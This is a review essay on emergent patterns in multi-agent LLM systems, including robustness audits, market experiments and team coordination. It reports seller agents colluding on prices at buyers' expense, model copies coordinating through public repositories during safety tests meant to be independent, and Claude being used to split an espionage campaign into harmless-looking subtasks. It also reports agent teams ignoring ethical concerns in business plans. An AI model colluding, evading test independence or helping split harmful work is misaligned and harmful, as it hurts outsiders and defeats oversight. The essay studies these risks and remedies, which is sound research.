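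Realism, meaning a comparison with human data, is unnecessary if nobody claims that the agents resemble people. The agents don't have to differ from one another either. If a company deploys a hundred copies of one model, their similarity will affect its customers whether or not interaction caused it. The separate-agents baseline is still needed to find out whether interaction caused the similarity, because cutting the channels between the copies won't help if they would have acted alike anyway.

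Unawareness is harder to judge. If sellers keep prices high because they recognise a textbook game, buyers still pay more. Recognition changes the explanation but not the harm, as with the objection that agents recall their training data. But the result would be misleading if agents knew they were in an experiment and behaved differently than they would in a real shop. Researchers could check this by making the market look more or less like a test, keeping the payoffs the same, and seeing whether prices change.

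### Changes that should not matter

A robustness audit repeats an experiment with small changes that should make no difference. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every agent had the same description, as a strategic player that wants to maximise its payoff. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when this description was a bulleted list instead of a paragraph.

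The same change shifted cooperation by about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have thought the format made almost no difference. Other details, such as how the prompt presented the history of the game, mattered much less.

A finding can still be valid if some changes make the pattern disappear. Ye and colleagues ask researchers to state their claim and decide in advance which changes are relevant to it. If a pattern disappears when fewer agents can talk to one another, the claim holds only for well-connected teams, whereas a pattern that disappears when a paragraph is reformatted as a list depends on an incidental choice of presentation.

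Some conclusions depend less than others on the choice of model and wording. Liu and colleagues tested five behavioural rules in a game about contributing to a public good, using 268 combinations of models and wordings. The rule with the most consistent effect ranked first in every random subset of eight or more combinations. But a rule about disliking inequality raised cooperation under some wordings and lowered it under others, so a study with a single wording could have reported either result.

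The software around the agents can also create or hide a pattern. In a version of the shared-store experiment that the second researcher wrote independently, the program rejected any reply with text before the command. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a sentence first, so all 50 of its runs were invalid. With the original prompts and a more tolerant program, all of its runs were valid, and agents read one another's entries in every run.

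In the same version, GPT-5 nano agents appeared to read one another's entries in 17 of 50 runs. Most of these reads were name collisions, in which two agents had saved values under the same generic name, such as "calc", and one got the other's value when looking up its own. When Abrahamsson and colleagues counted only reads of names that the reader had not used itself, 2 of the 17 runs remained.

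## What separates useful from undesired emergence?

The process that produces a pattern doesn't determine whether the pattern is useful. For example, repeating what worked before can save effort or entrench a bias. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), models described pictures over several turns. Models rewarded only for success kept repeating whole messages. Those also rewarded for brevity reused their earlier wording but dropped details such as "with triangle tail" in later turns, and still succeeded. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found that leading models formed such conventions poorly without extra training. In the naming game, repeating successful choices sometimes led groups to settle on a word that their members did not prefer when tested alone.

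Communication can also help or harm. Coding agents can use it to agree on who writes which part, but Anthropic's sellers used it to agree on minimum prices. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) therefore defines collusion by the harm it does to other agents or to outsiders. It leaves that judgement to the platform's operator, whose interests may differ from the buyers'.

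Four questions help to judge a pattern by its effects:

- Does the team achieve more than its agents would working apart with the same resources?
- Who is worse off because of the pattern, inside or outside the team?
- Does the pattern break a rule that the team's score leaves out?
- Does the pattern persist when the task, models, prompt or team size changes?

Persistence doesn't make a pattern good. It makes a useful pattern dependable and a harmful one hard to remove.

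Whether communication between agents looks useful can depend on whether the team is compared with agents working separately or with a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents and teams in 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and amount of computation. The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent in financial analysis to 70.0% worse in a planning game. The largest loss came from agents that worked separately and then pooled their results. Teams that communicated lost less in that game, but still did at least 39% worse than a single agent.

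### A useful, a harmful and a mixed pattern

Abrahamsson and colleagues observed agents coordinating through a shared store. This coordination was useful. It let agents solve problems they could not solve with private stores, nobody lost anything, and no rule prohibited reading another agent's entries. But it was fragile, because it depended almost entirely on one clause in the prompt.

Similar behaviour can break the rules in another setting. Anderson describes safety tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories, although their runs were meant to be independent. The results of such runs no longer show what a single agent can do alone.

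High prices in a repeated market are a harmful pattern. Suppose two sellers in the standard market charge 1.80, the price that patient agents reached in one experiment, instead of the Nash price of 1.47. Together they gain about 0.21 per potential buyer. For this demand formula, economists usually measure the buyers' benefit at a common price p as

0.25 × ln(1 + 2e^((2 − p)/0.25)).

Consumer surplus falls from 0.715 to 0.424, so buyers lose about 0.29, more than the sellers gain. The agents are scored on profit, which does not include this loss. The pattern persisted across several models and prompts, although differences in the sellers' patience or information weakened it.

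*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El et al., 2026) describes a mixed case. Teams of four agents ranked fifteen items by their usefulness after a yacht fire, and one agent, the expert, had the reasoning behind the correct ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the team's error was 56% larger than the expert's, and 59% larger when the other agents knew who the expert was. In a similar task about a crash on the moon, teams whose members proposed more compromises fell further behind their expert. The gap also grew with team size.

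The researchers then gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, but the result barely changed. They suspect that compromise limits a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's. For example, if three agents put an item 3rd and a saboteur puts it 15th, the average is 6th. The saboteur moves the team only a quarter of the way to its own ranking, and an expert who disagreed with the other three would have the same effect. Compromise is therefore more useful when an outlier is more likely to be a saboteur than an expert. The sabotage tests included no expert, so they don't show how a team would treat both at once.

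The same study's results on five sets of test questions are better than its title suggests. The reported shortfall of 6% to 41% is relative to an ideal team that answers correctly whenever any member has the right answer, even by a lucky guess. Teams that didn't know which member was the expert scored at most 2 percentage points below the best single model on four sets and 10.5 points below it on the fifth. They beat a majority vote without discussion on all five sets, by 2 to 14 points. Each set had only 100 questions, so most of these differences could individually be due to chance. Discussion may still have helped these teams, even though they wasted some of their members' knowledge.

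### How much freedom should a team have?

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) argues that developers should stop assigning roles, because agents can change roles freely and a fixed role imposes a limit that makes sense only for people. The study covers about 25,000 task runs with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The table shows its four main coordination methods.

| Method | How agents divide the work | Quality, 8 GPT-4.1-mini agents | Quality, 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents |
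|---|---|---|---|
| Central coordination | One agent assigns roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Fixed order | Each agent reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses a role or sits out | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Announced intentions | All agents announce a role, then make a final choice | 0.510 | – |
| Full autonomy | All agents choose at once and see only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 | – |

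The fixed order was 14% better than central coordination with Claude and 44% better than full autonomy with GPT-4.1-mini. Full autonomy did worst, so the results support limited freedom.

They also don't show that choosing roles freely caused the improvement. With a fixed order, agents choose their own roles and see other agents' finished work, whereas under central coordination they do neither. A configuration with a fixed order and assigned roles would separate the two effects. Dochkina also compared free and fixed roles in teams of eight, which comes closer to testing role choice alone. Free roles raised quality by 3.5% with Claude but lowered it by 9.6% with GLM-5, an openly available model. Much of the benefit of the fixed order may therefore come from seeing other agents' finished work.

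Dochkina's conclusion that weaker models need a rigid structure is still a hypothesis that researchers need to test on several models. Dochkina draws it from the GLM-5 result, but the study elsewhere counts GLM-5 among the strong models, and GLM-5 teams did 12% better with a fixed order than with central coordination. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, did best with a fixed order.

The scoring limits all of these conclusions. A separate language model scored each solution from one to four on each of accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and Dochkina divided the total by 16, so the lowest possible score is 0.25. On a scale that started at zero, the same results would give advantages of 21% and 87% instead of 14% and 44%, so the percentages mean little by themselves.

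The tasks were also artificial, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. A judge can assess whether such plans look complete, but nobody carried them out. Agents that extend finished text may well produce plans that look more complete and coherent, whether or not they would work better. Dochkina acknowledges that the study still needs human evaluation and real tasks.

Adding more agents didn't help either. On the simplest tasks, average quality was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, at 4.6 times the cost, and about 45% of the 256 agents didn't take part. Both scores are close to the maximum, so there was little room for improvement. The study gives developers a reason to let agents see one another's finished work before choosing what to do, at least where someone can check the result.

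### Do well-behaved agents make a well-behaved team?

Anderson warns that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members. In 2025, for example, hackers had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other copies of Claude then carried out.

Teams can also overlook rules without an attacker. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave single agents and teams twelve tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten asked for a business plan, such as one to raise a bank's profits, and were based on cases where US agencies had taken action against companies. In the other two, agents programmed a news recommender and a system for treating sepsis on a limited budget.

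With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents' business plans scored 2.9 points higher on ethics on a seven-point scale. Single agents also refused more often, but the gap was still 2.3 points when refusals were excluded. A language model gave these scores, and people who rated 74 of the plans found the same difference.

The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. Other agents did raise concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and later stopped writing to them. Only the second cause clearly depends on interaction. A lone agent asked only for the projections might ignore ethics too, and testing this would show how much of the gap comes from dividing the task.

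The gap also depends on the model and the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, it shrank with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.48 to 0.05 for the business plans and from 0.15 to 0.01 for sepsis treatment, but stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap, but its single agents already scored low. Better-behaved agents can therefore make a better-behaved team, but a developer has to test the team to find out.

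Dochkina proposes that people decide a team's mission and values and let the agents decide how to coordinate. But in experiments by Shen and colleagues, the way teams divided their work affected which values they respected. Letting agents decide how to coordinate is therefore safe only if someone also checks the finished work against the rules that the agents' separate tasks leave out.

### Can one remove the harm and keep the coordination?

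Experiments suggest that consequences curb collusion more reliably than written rules do. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied two firms that sell the same two goods. Each firm chooses how much of each good to make, and the price of each good falls as total output rises. The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each mostly makes one good.

The study builds on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, whose numbers show why firms would do this. The price of each good is 100 minus half the total quantity, and one firm can make it for 40 per unit and the other for 50. If they compete, they make about 47 and 27 units, and the price is 63.3. If the cheaper producer is the only seller, it earns the most by making 60 units and selling them at 70. When each firm sells only the good it makes more cheaply, its total profit rises from 1,444 to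 1,800 per round.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs each across six pairings of models. The first had no rules against collusion, and the second prohibited it in the prompt. In the third, a program monitored the firms' public quantities and enforced published rules with warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. It also told firms their status and how to return to good standing.

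Such a system deters collusion if the chance of a penalty times its size is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the example, a firm gains 356 per round by dividing the market. If it is fined half the time for doing so, the fine must be at least 712. On a profit of 1,800, a 35% fine is too small at 630, but a 75% fine is large enough at 1,350.

The researchers classed collusion as severe in 50% of runs without rules, 44% of runs with the written prohibition and 6% of runs with enforcement. Average collusion fell in all six pairings under enforcement. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so it mostly corrected firms after they had started to divide the market.

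But the researchers measured how firms divided the goods, not what buyers paid. Lin's agents often made about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If both firms do this with opposite goods, the result counts as severe collusion, although the price is 57.5, lower than under competition. Profits fell under enforcement, but partly because of the fines. The program also penalised much the same features the researchers measured, so firms could improve their scores without charging buyers less.

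Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, measured prices directly. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents competed in the standard pricing market for 300 rounds, using the profit-focused prompt from Fish and colleagues. Garra tested three remedies, with seven runs each:

- a warning in the prompt that a regulator monitors the market and may impose penalties
- a deduction from profit that grows with the size and duration of overcharging, without telling the agents the formula
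- a third seller that sets random prices close to the two-seller Nash price

The index in the table is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the joint-profit price.

| Remedy | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Deduction from profit | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

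The last row uses a lower Nash price of 1.39 because a third seller increases competition. Each remedy had only seven runs, so the order of the results is more informative than the exact numbers.

The deduction worked better than one would expect from its formula. If both sellers held the joint-profit price, the deduction would cut each seller's profit from 0.337 to about 0.17 per potential buyer, less than the 0.223 they earn at the Nash price. But at a common price of 1.65, each would still keep about 0.27, so moderate collusion remained profitable. The agents may not have found it, and more capable agents, or agents that knew the formula, might.

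Written instructions against collusion can also push prices too low. Keppo and colleagues told pairs of patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without saying how. Over five runs, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1. At that price, each seller earns about a tenth of its Nash profit. In the quantity experiment, however, pairs of GPT-5-mini agents colluded more when given a written prohibition. Their average collusion rose from 2.9 to 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. The wording and the market both differed, so a developer can't assume that an instruction that works in one setting will work in another.

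None of these experiments shows whether useful coordination would survive, because the agents were competitors and had little of it to lose. But losing it is a real risk. When Huang and colleagues charged agents a fee for helping an ally in the queue for a processor, the number of finished jobs fell from two to one.

A better test would use a team with a shared task. *Colosseum* (2026) offers a possible setting because it looks for collusion within cooperative teams. It opens a secret channel between some agents, then examines their messages and measures how much their coalition gains. Researchers could add a remedy to such a team and count it as successful if the coalition lost its advantage while the team still did better than separate agents.
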